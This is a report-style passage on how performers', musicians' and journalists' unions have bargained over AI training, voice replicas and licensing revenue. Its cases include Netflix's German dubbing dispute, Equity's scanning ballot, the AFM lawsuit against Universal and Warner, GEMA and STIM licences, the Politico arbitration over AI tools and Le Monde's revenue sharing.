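According to a post by the voice actress Vivien Faber, reported in heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*, actors began refusing Netflix work at the start of January. By early February, Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026) was describing a grassroots boycott. VDS, an association of about 600 voice actors, was the main group speaking for the objectors. Its chair, Anna-Sophia Lumpe, told Reuters that a large majority of voice actors had refused the terms. VDS has since estimated the share at two-thirds, but nobody outside the association has checked that figure.

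Netflix had reason to worry, because it depends on dubbing to sell shows across borders. Titles in languages other than English account for over a third of its viewing, according to company figures in Slator's *German Voice Actors Challenge Netflix Over AI Dubbing* (2026). VDS accused the company of threatening to replace German dubbing with subtitles if actors did not sign. A Netflix spokesperson confirmed to Murray that there was a letter and said the company took the concerns seriously. Netflix later told Reuters that people had misunderstood the clause.

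Netflix kept the clause, released several of its own productions without German audio, and recast some roles. TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix* reported in August that Natascha Geisler was the German voice of Jennifer Lopez until Geisler refused to sign. In November, *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reported that Netflix had replaced the German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* because of the dispute. Viewers may dislike a new voice for a familiar character, but the boycott cannot stop Netflix from hiring actors who are willing to sign.

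### Two legal opinions

VDS commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Spirit Legal, which advised actors not to sign. The firm argued that the training clause was invalid because it did not define a type of use, and that the general consent undermined the separate consent rules. It also doubted that the consent met the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because actors must accept or reject the whole contract and their right to withdraw consent means little if nobody can fully delete voice data from an AI system. The firm also objected to a clause that sends disputes to confidential arbitration. In American grievance arbitration, the union brings the case and learns the result, but if a German dubbing actor won in private, other actors could not use the result as an example.

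BFFS responded by commissioning a review from Artur-Axel Wandtke, an emeritus professor of copyright law at Humboldt University in Berlin. Wandtke (2026) found in *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal* that the firm had assumed legal effects with no basis in statute or case law. He thought the union's deal improved dubbing actors' position.

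Both opinions came from lawyers whom one side had hired, and German courts have not yet ruled on an AI clause in a dubbing contract. The claim that the general consent undermines the other consent rules looks weak because the supplement preserves them. The objection to all-or-nothing consent is harder to answer because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an actor who refuses this clause loses the job.

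The two organisations also disagree about strategy. According to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*, BFFS has over 4,300 members and VDS has fewer than 700, though BFFS represents actors of all kinds. BFFS accused its critics of pressuring insecure dubbing actors into a refusal that costs them roles and fees. Marcus Off, the German voice of Johnny Depp, defended the union, saying that without its contract there would be no AI rules with Netflix. That is a fair point, since Netflix alone would otherwise decide what the AOR contains.

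The union in effect kept control over AI voices but gave up control over training. Galaxus' *Netflix AI and dubbing artists a profession on the brink* reported that Till Völger, a BFFS board member, also relied on Netflix's assurance that it would not fully automate dubbing. The signed supplement contains a weaker statement, that Netflix intends to keep hiring German studios and dubbing actors.

### Complaints, a planned lawsuit and a pay rise

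In September 2026, VDS complained to the Federal Cartel Office that Netflix was abusing its market position, and several actors complained to Berlin's data-protection authority, according to Hesse's *Netflix unter Druck* (2026).

Klemm then announced that he would sue. Netflix had answered his request for the data it held on him, and VDS said the answer showed that the company had already trained AI systems on his recordings. His lawyer said nobody had asked Klemm or paid him. Knauth (2026) reported in *TV-News* on 3 November that the suit will allege violations of his personality rights, copyright and data-protection rights. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-liberties organisation that supports the case, expected to file it by the end of 2026. Netflix did not comment on the suit but said its use of AI complied with the law. If VDS is right, Netflix was training on recordings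 before it asked actors for permission in the new contracts.

Two weeks later BFFS and Netflix announced a new pay deal that starts on 1 January 2027. The annual pool for successful titles will rise from €475,000 to €750,000 (Schock 2026, *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt*). Netflix will also pay employer contributions to a broadcasting pension fund for the dubbing it commissions. The most successful series of the year will bring in about €71,000, so a cast of thirty sharing it equally would get roughly €2,400 each. The 2025 AI terms remain in force, and the announcement did not mention training. An actor who refuses to sign the AOR gets no share of new productions.

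### The German film agreement

German screen actors have a union contract, which BFFS and ver.di, a large service-sector union, negotiated with Produktionsallianz, the film producers' association. It took effect on 1 March 2025 and was due to run until 30 June 2026, according to Produktionsallianz's *Der KI-Tarifvertrag für die Film- und Fernsehbranche* (2025). WageIndicator's *Germany* (2025) reports that producers need an actor's consent to use a digital replica and must pay appropriately for it, and also mentions a review every six months.

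The contract protects actors when producers use generative AI to process or alter their performances or replace them with replicas, according to UNI Global Union's *First collective agreement on the use of AI in film and TV* (2025). It exempts conventional AI tools. As described, it does not cover training, so a producer could train a model on old episodes as long as it did not recreate any of the actors in them.

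Unlike an American union contract, a German one normally binds only companies and actors that belong to the organisations that signed it. After it expires, German law usually keeps its terms in force until another agreement replaces them, but only for people already employed under it. That would do little for actors whom producers hire film by film.

### Equity's ballot and the Pact offer

In Britain the performers' union, Equity, organised the refusal itself. In December 2025 it asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. Screen Daily reported that the union put the question to 7,746 actors, stunt performers and dancers who had worked since 2021 under its agreements with Pact, the producers' trade body. Turnout was 75%, and 99.6% voted yes. By comparison, fewer than one in five eligible members voted on SAG-AFTRA's 2026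 film contract.

The ballot was only indicative, and IBC explained that members could not lawfully take industrial action without a further, statutory ballot. But it showed producers that Equity could probably win that second ballot. The proposed action would cost performers less than a strike because they would still come to work and act. A producer can easily replace one actor who refuses a scan, but could not easily replace thousands who refuse at once.

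Pact improved its offer on AI after the vote, according to *Equity and PACT Continue Talks Over AI Protections for Performers*. C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) reported that Equity and Pact reached a three-year deal in November 2026, which Equity presented as the first collective AI protections for performers in UK film and television. The deal combines rules on digital replicas with higher minimum fees. Specified minimums for films with budgets above £50 million would rise by 24.1% over the three years, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Equity recommended that members approve the deal in a ballot due to close on 30 November.

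In October 2025 Equity also said it planned to coordinate bulk requests for personal data, to make companies disclose whether they had used members' images or voices in AI material without consent. Under British data-protection law, as under the GDPR, a person can ask a company what personal data it holds about her and why, and the company normally has a month to answer. Klemm's case suggests that such requests can produce useful information, at least when the company answers fully.

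### Refusal, data rights and training

Equity's threat to refuse scans gave it much more leverage over replicas than over training. Producers usually want scans to make replicas, but they can train models on ordinary footage, which performers would have kept providing. The German boycott did withhold training material, but only new recordings, and Netflix already had years of older ones. VDS also has no equivalent of SAG-AFTRA's rule against working for non-signatories.

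The only negotiated term in these disputes that clearly concerns training is the general consent in the Netflix supplement, which permits training without payment. American advertisers had accepted a ban on training without the union's consent. This is a much better result for performers, but breaches are hard to discover. An actor can send a data request without a contract or any prior suspicion, even to an AI company that has never dealt with her union.

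If Berlin's data-protection authority decided that actors had not freely consented, Netflix might have to offer them work without the training clause. Netflix could also argue that it has another legal ground for the training and does not need their consent, a position the words "to the extent required" already leave open.

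## Musicians: union contracts, label deals and collective licences

Copyright law treats a song (its music and lyrics) and each recording of it as separate works, which usually have different owners. An AI company that trains on a record copies both, so it may need permission from several owners, and the performers may not be among them.

The imaginary record "Paper Ferry" is a recording of a song by Ingrid, a Swedish songwriter. Maya recorded it in New York in 2019 and earns royalties under a contract with a Warner label. Lena sang backing vocals and Tom played the cello, both for session fees. Union contracts protect the three performers. Warner owns the recording and can license it to an AI company, and a collecting society can license Ingrid's song.

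### Singers and voice replicas

SAG-AFTRA represents singers as well as actors. Its Sound Recordings Code binds Warner, Sony, Universal, Disney and most of their subsidiary labels until 31 December 2026. SAG-AFTRA announced that members approved it with 97.69% of the vote. The code's AI terms are in an appendix, the *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*, which limits the words "artist", "singer" and "royalty artist" to humans.

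A label needs Maya's consent to release a recording that features a replica of her voice. As in film, she must agree separately to a described use. Her consent normally covers one project, which can be a whole album. But labels may still rely on any form of consent that a royalty artist gave before the agreement took effect. If Maya's old contract allowed Warner to simulate her voice, Warner may not have to ask again. An artist who has earned at least $7 million in royalties can also give blanket consent when selling her catalogue or similar assets.

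The definition of a replica is narrow because the software must have made it "exclusively" from recordings of one singer. Voice clones commonly build on a general speech model, so a label could argue that a clone of Maya does not qualify. An arbitrator would probably reject this argument because it would leave the clause with little to cover. The games contract avoids the problem by requiring only that a replica draw primarily on the performer's work. Blended voices are a clearer gap because the agreement does not treat them as replicas. In its example of a "Digital ABBA", clones of the four members are four replicas, but a single voice blended from all four is a synthetic voice, which the label can use without anyone's consent.

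Maya's record contract determines what she earns from a replica, while Lena gets three "sides". A side is the Code's unit of pay for session singing and covers roughly one track. The appendix seems to apply this payment to each released recording, but SAG-AFTRA's own summary, *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025), describes it as a minimum for each project. For a ten-track album, Lena would get thirty sides under the first reading and at least three under the second.

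If Maya says she never consented, she can ask the label to stop distributing the track. If the label makes a good-faith effort to do so as soon as reasonably possible, she can claim nothing further, and the label keeps what the track has already earned. If it doesn't, an arbitrator can order it to stop, bar future use of the track, and award her damages for her losses, up to the label's net revenue from the track. Because they can get a track taken down, musicians are better off here than games actors, who can win only money. But a label risks little by releasing a track when consent is doubtful and waiting for a complaint.

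The agreement also benefits labels, because Maya's promise to record only for her label now covers her replica. Unless she negotiates an exception, she cannot let another company make records with it.

When a label uses a synthetic voice in place of singers it would have hired, it must pay streaming royalties into an industry fund as though a human had sung. This applies only if U.S. copyright law protects the recording, a condition the union's summary does not explain. The Copyright Office does not register material that AI generated without human authorship, so the duty to pay is weakest for tracks made mostly or entirely by AI. Labels also have a reason to avoid such tracks, since anyone could copy them. If a label licenses a synthetic track for use in film or another medium, it must report this and, on request, bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". That duty lapses at the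 end of 2026.

The agreement's only provision on training is for confidential meetings, at most twice a year, about how labels use generative AI. The agreement probably doesn't cover a fan who makes a Maya song on an AI platform, because the consent rule applies when a label releases a recording. SAG-AFTRA's national board appointed a committee to negotiate a new Code, with talks planned for August 2026.

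### Session musicians and the "new use" clause

Tom's union is the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents instrumentalists, arrangers and copyists. Its Sound Recording Labor Agreement binds Sony, Universal, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. According to AFM's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet* (2026), the union and the labels extended the agreement to 31 July 2026.

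Under the AFM's definition, a musician must be a person, and any person who causes a computer or synthesizer to "play or produce music or sound" qualifies. Read literally, that covers a producer who types a request into an AI music generator, and the label would owe the producer a session fee. An arbitrator might decide, however, that the parties were thinking of synthesizers, not AI music generators.

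In July 2026 the recording industry proposed a different distinction for listeners. An upper-case "AI" would mark recordings whose creative elements come wholly or mainly from the technology, and a lower-case "ai" would mark those that humans substantially created with some AI help. Recordings with AI-generated lead vocals would get the upper-case mark, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here*. A recording with a replica of Maya singing lead could therefore earn her full royalties and still carry the "AI" mark.

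Tom's best argument for payment comes from Article 21(a) of AFM's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2024), the text of the 2017–2020 contract. If a label uses a record for a purpose that the agreement does not cover, it must pay the musicians what they would have earned under the AFM contract for that purpose. If "Paper Ferry" appears in a film, for example, Tom gets paid as though he had recorded it for the film, unless one of the lower rates for small licences applies. The label must also first tell the union which records it is using and for what.

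The AFM relied on this clause on 5 June 2026, when it sued Universal and Warner over their licences to the AI music companies Suno and Udio. Complete Music Update's *US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026) reports that the union accuses the labels of failing to identify the licensed recordings and failing to ensure that the musicians on them were paid. The union wants damages and an order requiring the labels to disclose the recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music* (2026). It has not asked the court for a veto, which Article 21(a) does not provide.

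Universal replied that the clause is "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", and applies only where another AFM contract already has a rate. Warner accused the union of trying to influence the negotiations through the court, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026). By mid-September Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the labels' motions to dismiss. If he denies them, the labels might have to disclose the licences, according to Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026).

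Universal has the better argument on payment. The formula depends on what another AFM contract would require, and musicians are not hired under contracts for making training data. The history of the clause also supports Universal, because the parties wrote separate rates for video games, mobile apps and consumer products when those markets appeared. The union answers that a label should not be able to keep all the money from a new market just because the contract does not yet cover it. The union's claim about notice is stronger than its claim for payment, because the duty to identify the records contains no rate and could apply even if the judge finds no payment due.

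A bargained price might resemble the existing rates. A label that licenses a record for a consumer product pays 3% of its licence revenue. If Warner earned $10 million from a training licence and the same rate applied, it would owe $300,000. Two-thirds would go to the Special Payments Fund and one-third to the Music Performance Trust Fund, so Tom would get no payment tied to "Paper Ferry".

The AFM has already won some AI pay in film and television. AFM Local 47's *AFM Musicians Ratify Motion Picture Agreements* says musicians receive compensation when producers use their performances "in conjunction with AI tools". *The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) Ratifies Contract*, from the studios' association, AMPTP, describes the terms as guardrails and compensation. Neither description clearly covers training. If the film contract did set a rate for training, the union would have the rate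 that Universal says is missing.

### The labels' deals with Udio and Suno

Udio and Suno generate complete songs from a short written request. The three biggest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Warner settled with Udio the next month and with Suno days later. Sony has settled with neither. The settlements included licences for new AI models.

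The labels have presented the deals as giving artists a choice. Udio's planned service would let fans make covers, remixes and new tracks from artists and recordings that have opted in, according to Music Business Worldwide. The music site mxdwn, citing Pitchfork, reported that the deals also limit training to artists who have opted in. But when Warner announced its Suno deal, it promised artists and songwriters control over their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in AI-generated music, and did not list recordings used as training data. The AFM alleges that both labels licensed "substantial portions" of their catalogues for past and future training.

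These accounts are consistent if the artist's choice mainly covers what users can make. Maya could then stop fans from generating a duet with her voice, but Warner could still license "Paper Ferry" to train a model on what a ballad sounds like. It isn't clear from the public terms whether this interpretation is correct. Either way, the featured artist opts in, and the announcements gave session players such as Tom no choice.

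Limits on downloads also protect Maya, because a fan who can download an AI-generated ballad can upload it to a streaming service, where it competes with her own records. After settling with Universal, Udio switched off downloads, gave users a short window to save existing songs, and planned to keep new creations inside its platform. Suno's limits were looser. It said free users would be able to play and share songs but not download them, while paying users would have a monthly download cap and could buy more. A closed platform can also count each song's plays, which makes it easier to pay the artists concerned, and can more easily remove a song if one of them objects.

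The labels have said artists will be paid, but they have not published the rates. The day after Universal's settlement with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for artists, asked what share artists would receive and how their consent would work. Maya's share presumably depends on her record contract and on how Warner divides money it receives for a whole catalogue. She could ask for an audit if her contract allows one, but it would be hard to follow if the AI company had paid a lump sum for a million recordings. The AFM says the labels refused even to tell it which recordings they had licensed.

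In June 2026, 31 groups representing artists, songwriters and managers wrote an open letter against deals without meaningful consent. Interspace Music's *Musicians’ Groups Demand Consent and Transparency in AI Licensing Deals* summarises their legal argument that AI licensing also needs image, personality and other rights that musicians mostly still hold. The argument is good for voices but weaker for a cello part that nobody would recognise as Tom's, and it depends on musicians keeping those rights. Music Business Worldwide's *Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition among 31 groups warning against misuse* cites Billboard's finding that record contracts, particularly in Germany and France, had begun to include clauses allowing labels to use recordings for AI training. A new singer who signs such a contract has consented in the same sense as a dubbing actor who signs Netflix's form.

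A licence from one label also does not make the whole model lawful. In September 2026, Universal and Sony sued over Suno's v6 models, which they say Suno trained indirectly on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

### What a songwriters' society can license

Ingrid's permission works differently because songwriters commonly assign some of their rights to a collecting society. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. The first company to take it was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make AI versions of songs. Under the licence, creators receive licensing fees and a share of revenue, and the AI company must use outside software to trace its outputs to the songs they draw on. Songfox uses software from Sureel.

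The German society GEMA, which has also sued OpenAI over song lyrics, published its own licensing model a year earlier. An AI company would pay GEMA 30% of its net revenue from the service, subject to a minimum. GEMA would also collect a share when somebody later uses the generated music, for example on a streaming service or as background music in a shop. This second payment could matter more than the first, because a song can earn money long after the user who generated it has cancelled their subscription.

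The 30% looks high beside the 3.6% of gross revenue that Ethovox agreed to pay its voice actors, but it was GEMA's opening price.

A society also has to divide the money among its members. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI music service has net revenue of €10 million a year and pays 30%, or €3 million, for a catalogue of one million songs. The society keeps 10% of that for its costs, which leaves €2.7 million. Ingrid's publisher takes a third of whatever "Paper Ferry" earns.

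| Rule for dividing the money | "Paper Ferry" earns | Ingrid receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount for every song | €2.70 | €1.80 |
| By estimated influence, with the song credited with 0.01% | €270 | €180 |
| By estimated influence, with the song credited with none | €0 | €0 |

An equal split is easy to check, but it pays the same for a forgotten jingle as for a song that thousands of users ask the model to imitate. Splitting the money according to influence can pay Ingrid fairly if the software measures influence correctly.

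### Attribution as a basis for payment

Attribution software estimates how much each work in the training data contributed to an output. In principle, one can define this exactly. Train a model on the whole catalogue, then train it again without "Paper Ferry", and compare how well each version predicts the new ballad. If L(x) is a model's error on output x, the song's influence is

influence = L(x) without the song − L(x) with the song.

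A positive number means the song helped the model produce that output. Calculating this for every song in a catalogue of one million would take a million extra training runs, so nobody does it. Some methods instead estimate the number from the finished model's weights. Others score how closely the output's sound or melody resembles songs in the catalogue. The second approach takes less computation and can work without access to the model, but an output can resemble a song that didn't influence it. A new ballad may resemble "Paper Ferry" because both use a common chord progression that the model learned elsewhere.

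The influence of a single song can be close to zero even if it is calculated perfectly. A model trained on 50,000 slow ballads will hardly change if one is removed, although together they taught it to write ballads. Rescaling the scores to add up to 100% gives everyone a share but also magnifies small errors in the estimates. Attribution is likely to work best when a user asks for something close to a particular song, and worst for requests such as "a sad song with a cello", which are probably more common.

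The feature that the user wants in that request may come from Tom's playing, but a licence for compositions pays Ingrid and her publisher, not him. A label could use similar software to divide its own licensing revenue among recordings, and a union could then bargain for the players' share.

Songwriters would also need a way to check the attribution scores, since a small change in the software could shift money between groups of members. The Ethovox formula, which counts hours of recorded speech, is much cruder, but the union can verify it from the company's records. A society could reasonably divide the training fee equally and use attribution only for the revenue from outputs.

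### Whose permission counts

Where the law requires permission, a company that wants to train on "Paper Ferry" generally needs it from both Warner, for the recording, and whoever controls Ingrid's reproduction right in the song. In Sweden that may be her collecting society, while in the United States it is more often her publisher. Whoever controls the song right can therefore block a deal that the label has already made, and an AI company with only STIM's licence still cannot copy Warner's recordings.

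Ingrid may have agreed only by joining the society, perhaps years before anyone offered an AI licence. A society can ask each member to opt in or rely on the rights that members have already assigned to it. EU law lets members withdraw categories of rights with no more than six months' notice, although a society may delay the withdrawal until the end of its financial year. This gives Ingrid more control than Maya, whose recording belongs to Warner whatever she thinks of its licences. Extending a collective licence to songwriters who never joined would further weaken the link to individual consent.

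Maya does decide for herself about replicas, but neither union has a veto over training yet. In October, the AFM launched a campaign for musicians' right to approve or refuse training on their music, ahead of talks due to resume in November, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026). The union had made consent, compensation and credit a priority when bargaining began in January (AFM, 2026).

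An individual veto would be awkward for records with many players. If "Paper Ferry" had a forty-piece string section instead of one cello, one player's refusal could keep Maya's record out of a licence that she and the other 39 players wanted. The union could hold the veto instead, as SAG-AFTRA does in advertising, and refuse licences that pay the players too little. Tom would then have a vote on the contract but no personal right to keep his cello out of a model.

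## Journalists: the Politico arbitration and shares of licensing revenue

The musicians' claim that Universal and Warner broke their union contract is still before a judge, but journalists at the American political news site Politico have already won a ruling and a remedy under an AI clause in their own contract. Their case concerned Politico's use of AI to write for its readers, not the training of AI models on journalists' articles, over which American news unions have won very little.

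### The clause and the two products

The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its energy and environment site, E&E News. It belongs to the NewsGuild, the largest American news union, and ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses for newsgathering must also meet its standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight.

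Neither rule gives the union a veto. Politico could presumably give notice, bargain to an impasse and then introduce a tool the union disliked, as long as people supervised it. Other news unions had asked for more. In 2023 the union at the Associated Press proposed 90 days' notice and a ban on AI doing editorial work, as Poynter (2023) reported.

Politico first used Live Summaries, its tool for AI-written coverage of events as they happened, at the Democratic National Convention in August 2024. The summaries appeared at the top of the homepage, and no editor had checked them. One used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's Stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union says Politico removed the errors quietly instead of following its usual correction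 procedure.

The union filed its first grievance that month. Politico used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate on 1 October. Even if it had given notice on the last day of the convention, the 60 days would have run until 21 October, so the second use was also too early. Both events were scheduled weeks or months ahead, so it is hard to argue that the news moved too fast for notice.

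The second product, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's expensive service for policy professionals. A subscriber could ask a question and receive a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to articles by named Politico reporters. No editor read these reports either.

Staff tested Politico's AI tool by asking about organisations they had made up. According to *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025), the tool generated claims that the "Basket Weavers Guild" was lobbying Congress on data privacy and that the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers" was working on a bill about taxing tips. Another of the tool's reports described *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as only at risk of being overturned, although Politico itself had broken the news of that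 decision. Futurism reported that when the union's chair, Ariel Wittenberg, asked about President Biden's oil policies, the answer contained only Trump's policies.

### "Outside the newsroom"

Politico made a different argument for each product. Union members interviewed by Reiber (2025), in *AI in Court*, said the company told the union that Live Summaries "were just transcripts" and didn't affect anyone's job, because reporters do not transcribe. Politico also denied that the summaries were newsgathering. If they were not, the rule on ethics and oversight would not apply to them.

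The main argument over the Report-Builder was about who had made it. At the hearing on 11 July 2025, a lawyer asked the deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, whether he would publish some of the tool's faulty reports as articles. He said he would not, because the information did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom", since the product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, citing Nieman Lab's report on the transcript). Politico's leaders had also compared the tool to a search engine for Politico's own reporting and stressed that it was still in testing.

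This argument has some merit. A union contract for journalists does not normally govern every product that their employer sells, and nobody expects an editor to approve each page of search results. But unlike a search engine, which shows readers what a reporter wrote, the Report-Builder wrote new sentences and cited reporters' work to support them. The argument about review is also circular, because Politico gave the absence of human oversight as one reason that its promise of human oversight did not apply. If that were right, a publisher could escape the rule by moving the work to another department and telling the editors not to look at it.

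The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had released both products without the notice, chance to bargain or oversight that the contract required. According to the vendor AI CERTs, which gives the fullest published explanation, he rejected the "outside the newsroom" argument because summarising a live event is newsgathering whichever department runs the software. This reasoning fits Live Summaries better than the Report-Builder, which reworked reporters' existing articles. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes him describing some of the Report-Builder's material as "erroneous and even absurd".

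The union's announcement gives most space to the arbitrator's remark that AI "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", which he limited to AI "as used in these instances". Employers could read this as an invitation to try again with a better model, and models have improved a lot since 2024. But Politico would have broken its duty to give notice even if every summary had been perfect. The errors mattered to the separate finding about ethical standards, and they surely helped the union's case with the public.

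Another arbitrator does not have to follow this decision, and other contracts may be worded differently. The decision is still the best available evidence that an AI clause in a union contract can bind a company that would rather read it narrowly.

### Twenty-one months

The union and Politico reached agreement on a remedy after months of talks. On 22 May 2026 the union announced, in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026), that Politico would close the Report-Builder and would not revive Live Summaries. Counting from the opening of the convention, the case took just over 21 months:

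- almost 11 months from first use to the hearing;
- four and a half months from the hearing to the award;
- almost six months from the award to the agreement.

The process was slow for software. The two events that Live Summaries covered were long over, so the remedy for that product was a promise about the future. The Report-Builder seems to have stayed available for about 14 months, nearly six of them after the arbitrator found that it broke the contract. The 2026 announcement dates the grievances over both tools to August 2024, but the Report-Builder launched only in March 2025, so the complaint about it must have come later.

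The union got a better outcome than the notice clause alone would have given it. An employer that skips notice and bargaining can usually be told to go back and do them properly, after which it may be free to proceed. The oversight rule was harder for Politico to satisfy because the Report-Builder answered each subscriber on demand. An editor would have had to read each report before the subscriber did, which would have removed most of the product's appeal. The live Darth Vader in Fortnite raised the same difficulty, but the games contract lets companies go ahead in return for a flat payment, while Politico's contract had no such provision.

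The journalists could also see the breach, an advantage that performers and writers worried about training do not have. It was on the homepage, and any staff member with access to the Report-Builder could type in a question and print the answer. Employees taped copies to a wall in Politico's office in Virginia.

Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision, according to *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025). They also wrote that new products were changing how people find news and that "we must adapt quickly".

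In November 2026 the company began testing a connector that lets some subscribers use its energy reporting inside chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. Politico supplies the articles, and the subscriber's chatbot writes the answers. Politico could therefore argue more strongly than before that it is not using AI for newsgathering. The union could reply that the answers still rest on its members' work and that no editor checks them. Politico has to give notice only if the connector materially affects journalists' jobs, which the company judges first.

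### Fifty-eight contracts

News unions have quickly added AI clauses to their contracts. MediaPost's *Fair AI* reported an early NewsGuild count of more than two dozen contracts with AI language. *It's Your Contract*, from the NewsGuild's parent union, the Communications Workers of America, puts the number at 58. More have followed, including a three-year contract that members at *The Philadelphia Inquirer* approved in autumn 2026.

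The count is a rough guide to protection because a contract that bans AI layoffs counts the same as one that sets up a committee to discuss AI. The union at the publisher Ziff Davis sought a rule that AI must not lead to layoffs or pay cuts, and its agreement requires the company to label AI-generated content that appears alongside members' work. Many other contracts set up joint committees of union and management, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. *How media unions stabilize technological hype*, Ananny and Karr's study of union statements and contracts, also found unions using bargaining to shape how newsrooms use generative AI, which is a separate matter from the sale of articles to AI developers.

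The newspaper chain McClatchy has given the same AI tool to several newsrooms, both union and non-union, which shows the effect of one of these clauses. The tool runs on Anthropic's model Claude and turns reporters' stories into summaries and versions for particular audiences. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) compared the results. At the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which has no union, the AI versions carry the line "Reporting by" and the reporter's name, followed by a note that AI helped produce them. At the *Sacramento Bee*, whose union ratified AI terms in February 2026, reporters withhold their names, and the line credits an editor instead. McClatchy's chief of staff for local news said the company would use reporters' bylines wherever a contract did not prohibit it.

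This kind of consent is narrow but effective. A reporter cannot stop the company from feeding her story into the tool, but she can keep her name off its output. Bryan Clark of the Idaho News Guild told CJR that a reporter who withholds her byline may appear to fall behind, because managers track page views. Unions at several McClatchy papers have also filed grievances, alleging that the company introduced the tool without the advance notice their contracts require for major technological changes. These cases could show whether the Politico ruling persuades other arbitrators.

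Most American journalists cannot use these clauses. Only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to CJR's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*.

### Le Monde's 25%

A staff journalist's employer normally owns her articles as works made for hire, so a publisher can license its archive to an AI developer without asking her. A clause like Politico's would not change that. Politico's owner, the German publisher Axel Springer, agreed in December 2023 to license its content to OpenAI, before the PEN Guild had a contract. Even if the deal had come later, the clause would probably not have required notice, because licensing old articles doesn't alter anyone's job duties.

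Journalists in France have done better on money. *Le Monde* gives its staff journalists 25% of the revenue from its deals with three AI companies, paid as a yearly bonus, according to *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026). Only the first deal, a multi-year agreement with OpenAI from March 2024, covers training. It also lets ChatGPT use the paper's articles in its answers. The May 2025 agreement with Perplexity excludes training, and the December 2025 agreement with Meta lets Meta's assistant draw on articles in real time and link to them.

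The share has a basis in French law. Publishers have their own right over certain online uses of their articles, called a neighbouring right because it exists alongside the author's copyright. Article L. 218-5 of the intellectual property code entitles journalists and other authors to part of what publishers earn from it. When Le Monde announced the OpenAI deal, it said that an "appropriate and equitable" portion of these rights would go to the newsroom. The law firm DDG likened the deal to the paper's earlier agreements with Facebook and Google.

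The law does not fully explain the 25%, however, because it requires an "appropriate and equitable" share without setting a percentage. *Le Monde* tied the neighbouring right to articles that ChatGPT refers to in its answers. It is less clear that the right covers training, since a trained model may never reproduce or mention a particular article. Brooker reports that the paper shares a quarter of the revenue from the deals as a whole, so its journalists may be getting a share of training income that the law does not guarantee them.

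The paper's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, presented this as the company's choice, telling Brooker that "we have decided to share". Briefly's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists* quotes a Nieman Lab passage that describes many agreements between French publishers and trade unions to pass on AI revenue. Both accounts may be true, since French unions bargain over a share that the law already guarantees journalists. Their negotiation is much easier than that of American unions, which first have to establish that their members are owed anything.

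When talks fail, a state commission can also rule on journalists' pay from these rights. The SNJ, a journalists' union, took the local newspaper group Publihebdos to it in July 2025. *Décision n° 2026/04* (Commission droits d’auteur droits voisins, 2026) lists as members a president, five representatives of publishers and press agencies, four from journalists' unions and one from an authors' society. The two sides therefore had five members each, and the president could break a tie.

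*Le Monde* has not published what the AI companies pay. Dreyfus put the newsroom at 570 staff, so if all of them shared the bonus equally, each €1 million a year in AI revenue would bring each person about €440. The newsroom's share is roughly seven times the 3.6% of gross revenue that the voice company Ethovox promised its performers, though GEMA asked AI music services for 30% of net revenue.

A reporter who objects to OpenAI training on her investigation still receives the bonus but cannot stop the training. The French system covers the third of the five questions, what the company pays, but the publisher decides whether to allow training.

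### The American demands

In the United States, newsroom staff get no share of the revenue when their publisher signs an AI licence, according to Nieman Lab. American news contracts also seem to have no equivalent of the screenwriters' right to notice of a training licence, let alone the advertisers' ban on training without union consent. Two disputes could change this.

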